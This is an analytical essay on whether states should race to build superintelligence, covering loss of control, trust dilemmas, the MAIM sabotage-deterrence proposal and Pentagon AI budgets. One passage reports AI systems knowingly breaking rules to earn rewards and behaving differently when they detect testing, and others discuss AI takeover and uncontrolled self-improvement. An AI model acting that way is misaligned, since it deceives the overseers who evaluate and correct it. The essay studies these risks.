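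If Kreps is right, a race need not make war more likely. But she assumes that governments can see each other's test results and the scale of each other's training runs, and she wants them to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to increase secrecy, because developers will hide ideas that competitors could copy. Aschenbrenner, for example, wants to move the researchers to a secure site. Kreps also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which makes the murky period look long. Rendall and colleagues point out that many people now expect AGI within a decade. If it does arrive that soon, haste would save less time.

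Her chapter argues for fast and open development, which is not what most advocates of a race want. But it also contains a warning for Katzke and Futerman. If states agreed to hold back, the murky period could last for decades, and each state would have to keep checking that the others had no hidden project.

### Losing control, and what a lead can buy

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is overall, but they argue that it must be worse if superintelligence is militarily decisive, and they think it also becomes more likely. It is worse almost by definition, because a system that could beat the world's armies could beat the army of the country that built it. It is more likely because, to dominate rivals with good AI of their own, a system would have to improve extremely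 fast, perhaps by doing AI research itself. Methods that controlled last month's version might fail on this month's, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a race would use up that time. If racing doubles the speed of development, a better generation of AI replaces each one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or use it for safety work. Much safety research also consists of tests to detect when a system is dangerous. These tests are useful only if the developer can stop, which is very hard in a race.

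By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues had recent evidence that such warnings might not come. They cite the Hugging Face incident as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to earn the rewards they were trained to seek. They also report that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

Aschenbrenner replies that a country can use part of a long lead for safety work. A race might then postpone caution until the most dangerous stage rather than eliminate it. This argument has some merit, because researchers probably learn most about controlling a very powerful system by studying one that is nearly as powerful. Three months of safety work just before superintelligence could therefore be more useful than a year of it now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include a version of this point among the main arguments for racing.

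The plan works only if the country can get a long lead, keep it, avoid being attacked because of it, and then be willing to use it to pause. Catching up tends to be easier than pushing ahead, and theft could erase a lead overnight. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three, and only level five would stop the best-resourced state attackers. If Katzke and Futerman are right about war, a lead long enough to allow a real pause is also long enough to frighten a rival into attacking. The country may also be unwilling to pause. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. The White House accord, with its outside auditors, suggests slightly more concern, but it doesn't commit anyone to a pause.

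A few months would also do little about some of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Somebody uses obedient AI to seize power.
- A state starts a preventive war.
- Smaller disruptions pile up until society breaks down.
- People hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer run things.

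Technical work on making AI follow its developers' intentions directly addresses only the first. The rest need laws, treaties and new habits, which take years no matter who is ahead. Aschenbrenner's reply is therefore a good reason for a country that already has a lead to use it carefully, but a poor reason to speed up to get one.

Campaigners who hold this view focus on loss of control. Max Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. When the Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, he answered in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024) that "an AGI race is a suicide race". He considers it almost inevitable that a race would produce an uncontrollable intelligence, and he accuses the Commission of scientific fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. If he is right, no country could gain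 anything by winning, and the rest of the argument is hardly needed.

But Tegmark also says that the world's leading experts agree nobody can predict or control such a system, and this is too strong. Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, which is alarming but not a consensus. Someone who puts the chance of losing control at 5% can still accept Katzke and Futerman's version of the argument but has to reject Tegmark's. Tegmark does support some military AI, since he wants the United States to build what he calls Tool AI for defence as well as for industry and health care.

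### Power at home

Advocates of an American victory usually say that it would protect liberal democracy from China. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system able to defeat foreign armies would also make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but a superintelligence would refuse one only if its designers had built it to respect some law above its operators. Working out which law, and who decides, would take public debate, which a secret and hurried project would not have. Hadshar and Davidson have a similar concern about a merged Western project.

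This argument gives the United States a stronger reason to hold back than it gives China. China's leaders already govern without competitive elections, so they may see concentrated power as a benefit. Xi Jinping might fear that the head of such a project would turn on him, but he could respond by keeping the project under his own control. The difference is a problem for a theory that requires both countries to want restraint.

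Rendall and colleagues mention internal dictators only briefly. One of their three main risks is simpler: the United States could race and lose. That is a reason to stay out if American racing is what makes China race. Otherwise it is a weak reason, because a country that stays out can lose too. They think China has not obviously started racing, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Doubts about the prize

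James Fearon doubts that AGI could reliably disarm a prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the first premise is wrong and the whole argument is in doubt. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so even a state with a far larger economy and better conventional forces couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or turn a society against itself.

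If he is right, Katzke and Futerman can no longer argue that superintelligence would give rivals a rational motive for a pre-emptive war, or that losing control of it would mean losing to something stronger than any army. But the advocates of a race also lose their main reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman could accept that outcome, since they only borrowed the premise from those advocates.

Rendall and colleagues answer Fearon that fear of a disarming first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. This is a good answer, and it agrees with Karl Mueller's point that stability depends on what leaders believe. They also object to Fearon's complaint that people cannot define a superintelligence they cannot conceive of. They say viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The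 comparison shows that a decisive superintelligence is possible, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different doubt about what the winner would gain. If AI progress is divided into capability levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so coming first would not be enough without a very large lead. They accept that AI that rapidly improved itself might create such a lead, but the same speed would make it more likely that no human controlled the winning system.

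Together, these papers imply that racing for superintelligence is terribly dangerous if superintelligence is decisive, and that there is much less to win if it isn't. An advocate of racing can reply that the prize may lie in between, such as faster economic growth and better cyberweapons than a rival has. A government might find that worth some risk, and nobody would start a nuclear war to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count the pursuit of such a prize as racing to AGI, and Katzke and Futerman treat it as ordinary technological competition. Much of what governments want from AI is probably of this kind. Competing for it may still be unsafe, but these arguments don't show that it defeats its own purpose.

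### Whether restraint can hold

The most common reply is that if the United States holds back, China will go ahead and win. People who make this reply reject the last step of the argument, that states will hold back if they trust each other. They treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which racing is the best choice only if the other side races.

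The table uses invented numbers for the value of each outcome to one state. The first column shows the case for racing as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it.

| Outcome for the state | Case for racing | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

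Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, p has to be above one third. With the numbers in the first column, holding back is not better at any value of p.

How much trust a government needs depends on the size of the numbers as well as their order, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order matters. If holding back alone were worth −100 instead of 0, Katzke and Futerman's threshold would rise from 11% to 93%. A government that thinks superintelligence is decisive would surely dread being left behind. It could justify holding back on little trust only if it thought a race between both sides would be almost as bad as being left behind.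 Katzke and Futerman do think so, which is why they say that inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

The argument depends just as much on the value of racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, but the result is still a prisoner's dilemma. To escape it, they have to show that a state does worse by building AGI unopposed than it would if nobody raced. This is plausible for a state that wants only to survive, since dominance would add little to its safety and even a small chance of losing control of the AGI would deter it. A state that wants dominance for its own sake might accept the risk. To show why China would feel threatened, Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calling for democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". The quotation also suggests that some people in the race want more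 than survival.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. An American government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the choice. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argue that shared dangers or self-interest could lead states to cooperate.

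Much therefore depends on whether states can check on each other. Katzke and Futerman think states can, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. They also expect such a project to look different from civilian AI. This is doubtful as long as companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres they can build, because a satellite photograph doesn't show what a building's chips are computing. Katzke and Futerman admit that checking would be even harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

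Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic, because holding back gives the rival less reason to race and racing may create the opponent the state feared. The reply about China therefore doesn't refute them, but it leaves them with a strong case for seeking joint restraint and a much weaker one for stopping alone.

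Rendall and colleagues add that, even without an agreement, a government can fund safety research and give away the results. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to lose control of a warhead. Sharing a reliable way to keep AI under control would be more awkward, since it would also make a rival's military AI more dependable.

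## The view that rivals would stop a project before it finished

Katzke and Futerman treat the danger of attack as a reason to stay out of a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using the same danger as a deterrent. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's AI chief. They expect that if a state tried to dominate the world by building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. A state that saw this coming would have little reason to try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War.

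If they are right, a national project could have all the money and talent it wanted and still never reach superintelligence. They therefore reject a Manhattan Project for AI, which the U.S.-China Commission had proposed four months earlier. The proposal assumes that China would not interfere while the United States either gained permanent superiority or lost control of its system, and they think no major power would accept either outcome. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that frontier data centres give off too much heat to shelter easily underground.

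### From spying to missiles

The response would start with spying. If a rival's project looked threatening, a state could move on to covert sabotage of a training run, then to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. The earlier steps give the other side a chance to back down and let the attacker find out whether it needs to go further.

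Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because the likelihood of failure is what deters a government.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states already have the means and the motive to stop a rival's project, but that this arrangement, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), needs upkeep to stay stable. They say governments should tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people, and eventually accept inspections. Governments should also avoid protecting their data centres so heavily that rivals panic. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM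 only has to hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify.

The strategy has two other parts. Under nonproliferation, governments would track advanced chips and make developers guard their model weights, so that terrorists and other hostile groups could get neither. Under competitiveness, the United States would build more chips at home, in case it lost access to Taiwan's factories, and would bring AI into its economy and armed forces. Nonproliferation is hard to combine with MAIM because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* observes, security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to spy on projects and sabotage them.

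### Seeing the project in time

The threat works only if a rival can see the project, judge its progress in time and disable it, and if both sides have the same idea of what would trigger an attack. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) breaks these conditions into a longer list and adds that the attacker must be willing to act and that the threatened loss must outweigh what the project's owner hopes to gain.

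AI training could be easier to hide than a nuclear missile launch, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and even a project in plain view might reveal little about what its system could do. Jason Ross Arnold makes a related argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm or a new way to learn from data may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

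A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and attack, only to learn that the chips were for a nationwide cloud service. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing until too late. Spying also creates suspicion, because an agent who can measure a project's progress can probably steal its results too. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watched the other with near paranoia.

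Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. States that couldn't see each other's projects would be tempted to attack early even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM, and inspections would at least let them see more. This is fair, but it doesn't make the threat any more reliable. Abecassis also finds the argument circular, because a state is supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but it can't credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to see. Hendrycks and Khoja propose starting with ordinary espionage, since they consider security at most laboratories remarkably lax. That may work against today's companies, but it would work less well if a government moved the researchers to a guarded site.

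### Agreeing on what triggers an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without human involvement. A large fleet of AIs designing its own successors could quickly open a huge lead, and people might lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja say AGI would be too vague a trigger, so a military project could reach AGI, by some definitions, without crossing their line.

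This view is harder to sustain if a recursion has no obvious start, which may be the case. Abecassis worries about "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. In this scenario, a state advances by steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. A government that automated 90% of its AI research, then 95%, could claim at each point that people were still in charge. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering and that this is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself, but nobody has attacked a data centre over it.

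Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed to train frontier models, which outsiders can monitor more easily. He doesn't object to force as such. His institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. But an earlier line would delay useful AI and mean threatening a country over chip factories and data centres whose purpose might be harmless.

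Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test them. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat, from the first Trump administration's nuclear policy, but argue that it might deter China from sabotaging an American AI project, because China couldn't be sure that the response would stop short of nuclear war. If vague American threats work as well as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they would also protect American data centres.

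### Stopping the project, or only slowing it

Mazarr returned to the subject in 2026 with *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which repeats the RAND objection that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think attackers would need to do much less, because a frontier project relies on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge buildings, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes the energy supply among the possible targets. The disagreement is partly about what an attack would have to achieve. Destroying a country's whole AI industry would take hundreds of strikes, but interrupting its most advanced project might take only a few, provided the attacker knew which sites mattered.

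Even a successful attack might only delay a project. Developers keep earlier versions of a model and can restart from the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, but espionage, cyberattacks and missiles never stopped development. He admits the sample is small. He worries that a delay won't deter a state that hopes to dominate the world, so its rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, and that threat is much more likely to lead to war.

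Rehman and colleagues similarly object that the threat of attack gives a state little reason to stop, because it loses its programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked. This seems too strong. A government that gave up only the recursion would keep its data centres, its commercial AI and its peace with its neighbours, all of which it could lose in an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Threats would make the most dangerous methods less attractive, force an ambitious state to spend money on protection, and expose its intentions if it continued anyway. They still believe that in practice no state would continue regardless of the consequences. But these benefits are more modest than the reliable sabotage in the original strategy, and they would not necessarily stop a determined national project.

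### Whether anyone would attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that tempt states into preventive war. As in Karl Mueller's argument about stability, much depends on what leaders believe. A government has a reason to attack if it expects AGI to give its rival a large military advantage. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, points out that people who convince politicians that AI will change the world may also make a preventive attack more likely.

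Mazarr doubts that either government holds such beliefs yet. American officials assume that they're ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect gradual competition rather than an approaching moment of defeat. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need no special belief in superintelligence to act, because their job already includes spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it. They're right about the milder steps, but a president would want much better reasons for a missile strike on another nuclear power.

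Those reasons depend partly on nuclear weapons. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of an AGI race won't rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, as James Fearon expects, and that if AGI does threaten deterrence, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to threaten a nuclear strike.

Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. The second attitude may be changing. In March 2026, Iran, already at war with the United States, bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that data centres are vulnerable, but they are very weak evidence of whether a state at peace would start a war to stop a rival from training a model.

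### A project with six months to go

Suppose a government begins a secret project that needs six months to reach superintelligence. Its rival needs four months to detect the project and then three to act, so the project would finish a month before the rival could stop it. A government that knew these numbers would have no reason to fear sabotage.

The rival could be ready sooner if it prepared its attack before detecting anything, which Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber commands to do routinely. If it then needed only one month to act, it would be ready after five months. The table shows how this prepared rival fares when the project changes, and the effect of an earlier red line. All the numbers are invented.

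| Case | Months the project needs | Months to detect it | Months to act | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared rival | 6 | 4 | 3 | Project, by 1 month |
| Prepared rival | 6 | 4 | 1 | Rival, by 1 month |
| Prepared rival, site hardened before the start | 6 | 4 | 3 | Project, by 1 month |
| Prepared rival, hardening that delays the project | 8 | 4 | 3 | Rival, by 1 month |
| Prepared rival, project dispersed over many sites | 7 | 6 | 2 | Project, by 1 month |
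| Prepared rival, research twice as fast | 3 | 4 | 1 | Project, by 2 months |
| Unprepared rival, red line at data-centre construction | 18 | 4 | 3 | Rival, by 11 months |

Hardening a project against attack helps only if it slows the attacker more than it slows the project. Hendrycks and Khoja count on hardening being slow and expensive, which is plausible for a company busy competing but less so for a state that has spent years preparing a site. Hardening could also make an attack more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who see deterrence as promising, warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Spreading a project over many sites makes it harder to find and gives the attacker more targets to hit, but training may take longer.

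Faster research is the most serious problem for the rival, because the rival then doesn't detect the project until a month after it has finished. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence. Some people expect it to take days or weeks, in which case no preparation would help a rival that waited for the recursion to begin. Abecassis's earlier red line gives the rival far more time, because that time is counted from when the builders start.

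A rival that is ready in time may still fail to stop the project. Suppose it strikes after five months and sets the project back four. The project would then finish in month ten unless the rival struck again, and the two governments could repeat this for years, as the teams in Abecassis's war games did.

An unprepared rival has a worse choice. If it discovers the project four months in, it has two months left to stop it but needs three to do so quietly. It could give up or fire missiles at once. The two-month deadline is also a guess, since the project might take two more years or never finish.

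### Military and commercial projects

A military project would probably take longer to detect than a commercial one, because it has no customers to impress or products to announce, and its staff would be under closer watch. It would also be harder to break into. In the table, both differences favour the project.

Once a rival had found a military project, it could judge the project's purpose more easily than a company's. A large AI cluster on an army base is unlikely to be serving consumers, while a company's data centre might serve millions of ordinary users and train a dangerous model in the same week. An attack on the company would cut off those users, and might be hard to justify if it turned out that no dangerous model was being trained. A national project that merged the leading laboratories could also concentrate its computing power in a few places, which would weaken RAND's objection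 about hundreds of targets.

Threats against a military project go straight to the government that can cancel it. If the developer is a company, a foreign state has to threaten the government, which then has to make the company stop. Abecassis thinks governments may let firms carry on because they fear that stepping in would ruin their chances of winning the race. But a government would surely be quicker to retaliate for an attack on its armed forces than on a private firm, and its rivals know this.

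On balance, a military project looks harder to stop but more likely to make rivals try. That combination is dangerous, and it counts against the idea that putting AGI under military guard would make a country safer.

### Preparing to survive an attack

The RAND critics have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling decisively behind, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a tougher AI industry and defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster however the race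 goes, not to win it or slow it down.

These plans are almost the opposite of MAIM, which needs AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace depended on each side being able to survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja think such comparisons with nuclear weapons are unhelpful, and that a race between opaque, heavily protected projects would cause the panic everyone wants to avoid.

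Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI would advance. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single month gives one country absolute power. A state could then let its rival's project run, because it would have time to respond to the results. If recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a decisive one within months, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and the dispersed, hardened data centres that Mazarr recommends would leave a frightened government with fewer options short of war.

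## What defence budgets can buy in money, chips and people

The argument about sabotage assumes that a defence ministry could build AGI or at least come close, because rivals would have little reason to attack a military project that could never finish. That would have been easy to assume in the 1960s, when the Pentagon paid for much of the world's AI research. It is harder to defend in 2026, when four American companies plan to invest about 25 times as much in a year as the Pentagon has requested for AI supercomputers.

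### When the Pentagon paid for the field

In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, opened an office for computing research. A year later the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about $2 million for a computing project that included Marvin Minsky's AI group. It also supported John McCarthy at Stanford, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what became Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers largely chose their own problems. A few million dollars a year could dominate the field because so few others were funding it. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a National Research Council history, describes how federal money, much of it from DARPA, sustained American AI research for decades before companies saw much use for it.

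The Strategic Computing Initiative was a much more deliberate attempt to buy machine intelligence. It ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. Japan had recently announced a national project to build intelligent computers, and DARPA wanted to stay ahead. It planned to develop better chips for faster computers, which would run software that could see, understand speech and reason. It would then use this technology in three military products: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

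The programme never combined its layers as planned. In 1985 the driverless vehicle followed a test road near Denver at walking pace. DARPA's managers and priorities changed, and in the late 1980s the agency cut its spending on AI. The money helped develop parallel computers and speech recognition, and DARPA also supported ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon that learned to steer by watching a human driver. But the programme didn't produce machine intelligence. A bigger budget probably wouldn't have changed that, because the methods that eventually worked needed far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s.

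In September 2018 DARPA promised more than $2 billion over several years for AI Next, a campaign to build systems that could understand context and explain their decisions. By then companies had taken the lead. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. According to Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024.

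Defence money still paid for the early research behind some commercial products. DARPA funded a project on office-assistant software at the research institute SRI, which turned part of the work into a company called Siri. Apple bought the company in 2010. This was a respectable return on public money, but Apple ended up with the product and the engineers.

### Two surveys of AGI projects

In 2017 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, searched publications, websites and other open sources for every project working towards AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists the 45 projects he found, in 30 countries, and records each one's institution, country, size, goals, safety work and military connections. Few had military connections that he could identify. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain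 Project, a European academic programme. McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects, and military connections were still the exception.

Both surveys are out of date. They counted a professor with a few students and DeepMind as one project each, which made sense when nobody knew whether AGI would come from a clever design or a big computer. Since then, the cost of training a leading model has put most of the 72 projects out of contention. "Military connection" also no longer helps to tell projects apart, because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025. The surveys relied on open sources, so they could not have found a secret project. They are good evidence that armed forces weren't visibly leading the field in 2017 or 2020, but they don't show who leads it now.

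### The AI Arsenal

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $29.5 billion for what it calls the AI Arsenal, in its budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The money would pay for data centres at several sites, built to the standards for handling top-secret intelligence, and for the chips and supercomputers to fill them. The department now pays for "scattered clusters" of chips and wants one organised system, according to budget documents cited in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. An official told the outlet that the rest of the federal government would use the system too.

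Breaking Defense's *Munitions at risk?* reports a larger request of $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* describes the same sum as a multi-year investment in a "sovereign AI arsenal". The $29.5 billion is probably part of this, but none of these accounts explains how the two figures are related. The programme is new, and one of its procurement lines received no money in either of the previous two years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

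Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. The table compares several sums with that figure, without adjusting the older ones for inflation.

| Money | Amount | Compared with $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, ten years | about $1 billion | 0.1% |
| AI Next, several years | over $2 billion | 0.3% |
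| AI Arsenal, request | $29.5 billion | 4% |
| All government-owned AI infrastructure, request for several years | $46 billion | 6% |
| Drone programme, request | $53.6 billion | 7% |

The 4% figure overstates the Pentagon's position in one way, because it compares a request that needs Congress's approval with plans that the companies can carry out on their own. In other ways it understates that position. Much of the companies' money pays for computers that store customers' files, choose advertisements and answer millions of people's questions, and a military project would not need most of that. The $725 billion is also spread across four competing companies. To be first, a state has to outdo the best single project, which is easier than outspending the whole industry. Divided equally, the $725 billion would come to about $181 billion per company, and the AI Arsenal would be 16% of that.

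### What Congress has done with the request

By early December 2026 Congress had approved none of this money. The administration had requested about $1.1 trillion for defence through the ordinary annual bills and another $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority. The $350 billion includes the AI infrastructure. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allots $102.5 billion of it to "next generation technology and autonomy", which covers AI and drones.

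The plan met resistance from Republicans as well as Democrats. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee called it "risky and uncoordinated". *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that House Republicans proposed a package in July with only $60 billion for defence, and that the Senate didn't vote on its own version before the November elections. The Democrats won those elections and take control of Congress in January. On 18 November the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, said it was an open question whether he had the votes. By early December the package appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

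The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the ordinary defence bill. The most prominent transfers in the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* are for munitions, fighter aircraft, drones and the Golden Dome missile shield. Unless the committee also funded the AI Arsenal in a less prominent line, the programme still depends on the stalled package.

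The ordinary spending bill isn't law either. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that Congress had finished none of its 12 annual spending bills by 30 November, and that a temporary measure was funding the government until 11 December. Temporary measures normally continue existing programmes and don't let departments start new ones, so a programme with no earlier funding probably couldn't begin under one.

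The war with Iran has made the competition for money worse. In CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*, Thune sums up the case for the extra $350 billion as "we're running out of everything", meaning weapons and supplies. When money is short, a defence ministry has to weigh chips against missiles that its forces may need next month, a disadvantage that a company like OpenAI doesn't have.

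Even if Congress approved the full amount, a single payment would suit a training project badly. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said the department had put one-off increases and fast-changing technologies into the reconciliation request because that money is more flexible. One-off funding makes sense for building a data centre, but leading developers replace their chips every few years and keep expanding. The Senate Appropriations Committee makes a similar complaint about weapons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, because it thinks they need steady annual funding. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress provided it. A company that committed its computing budget that slowly would quickly fall behind.

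### Drones, loans and science

The Pentagon's request for drones is larger than its request for AI infrastructure. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys uncrewed weapons, would rise from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief. Breaking Defense puts the request for the closely related Drone Dominance programme at $53.6 billion, including $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against enemy drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Little of that money would help to train a general model, so adding it to the AI Arsenal would greatly overstate the Pentagon's ability to compete with the leading developers.

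Congressional committees have backed only a small part of the drone request. The House committee's bill gives the group $1 billion. The Senate committee's bill adds $3 billion for it, as part of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

The Pentagon can also lend up to $200 billion through its Office of Strategic Capital, and the 2027 request includes $20 billion to cover what such loans cost the government. In September 2026 the office was discussing a loan of about $5 billion to Fluidstack, a data-centre company that works with Google and Anthropic. 凤凰网's *美国国防部拟向AI云计算公司Fluidstack提供50亿美元贷款，强化本土数据中心供应链* (2026) ("Pentagon plans to lend AI cloud company Fluidstack $5 billion to strengthen the domestic data-centre supply chain") reported the talks, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. The money would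 go to American suppliers of data-centre parts. Lending lets the Pentagon influence far more investment than its budget could pay for, and it can sometimes take shares in the borrower. But the borrower would own the computers and choose the researchers, so loans mostly strengthen the companies' lead.

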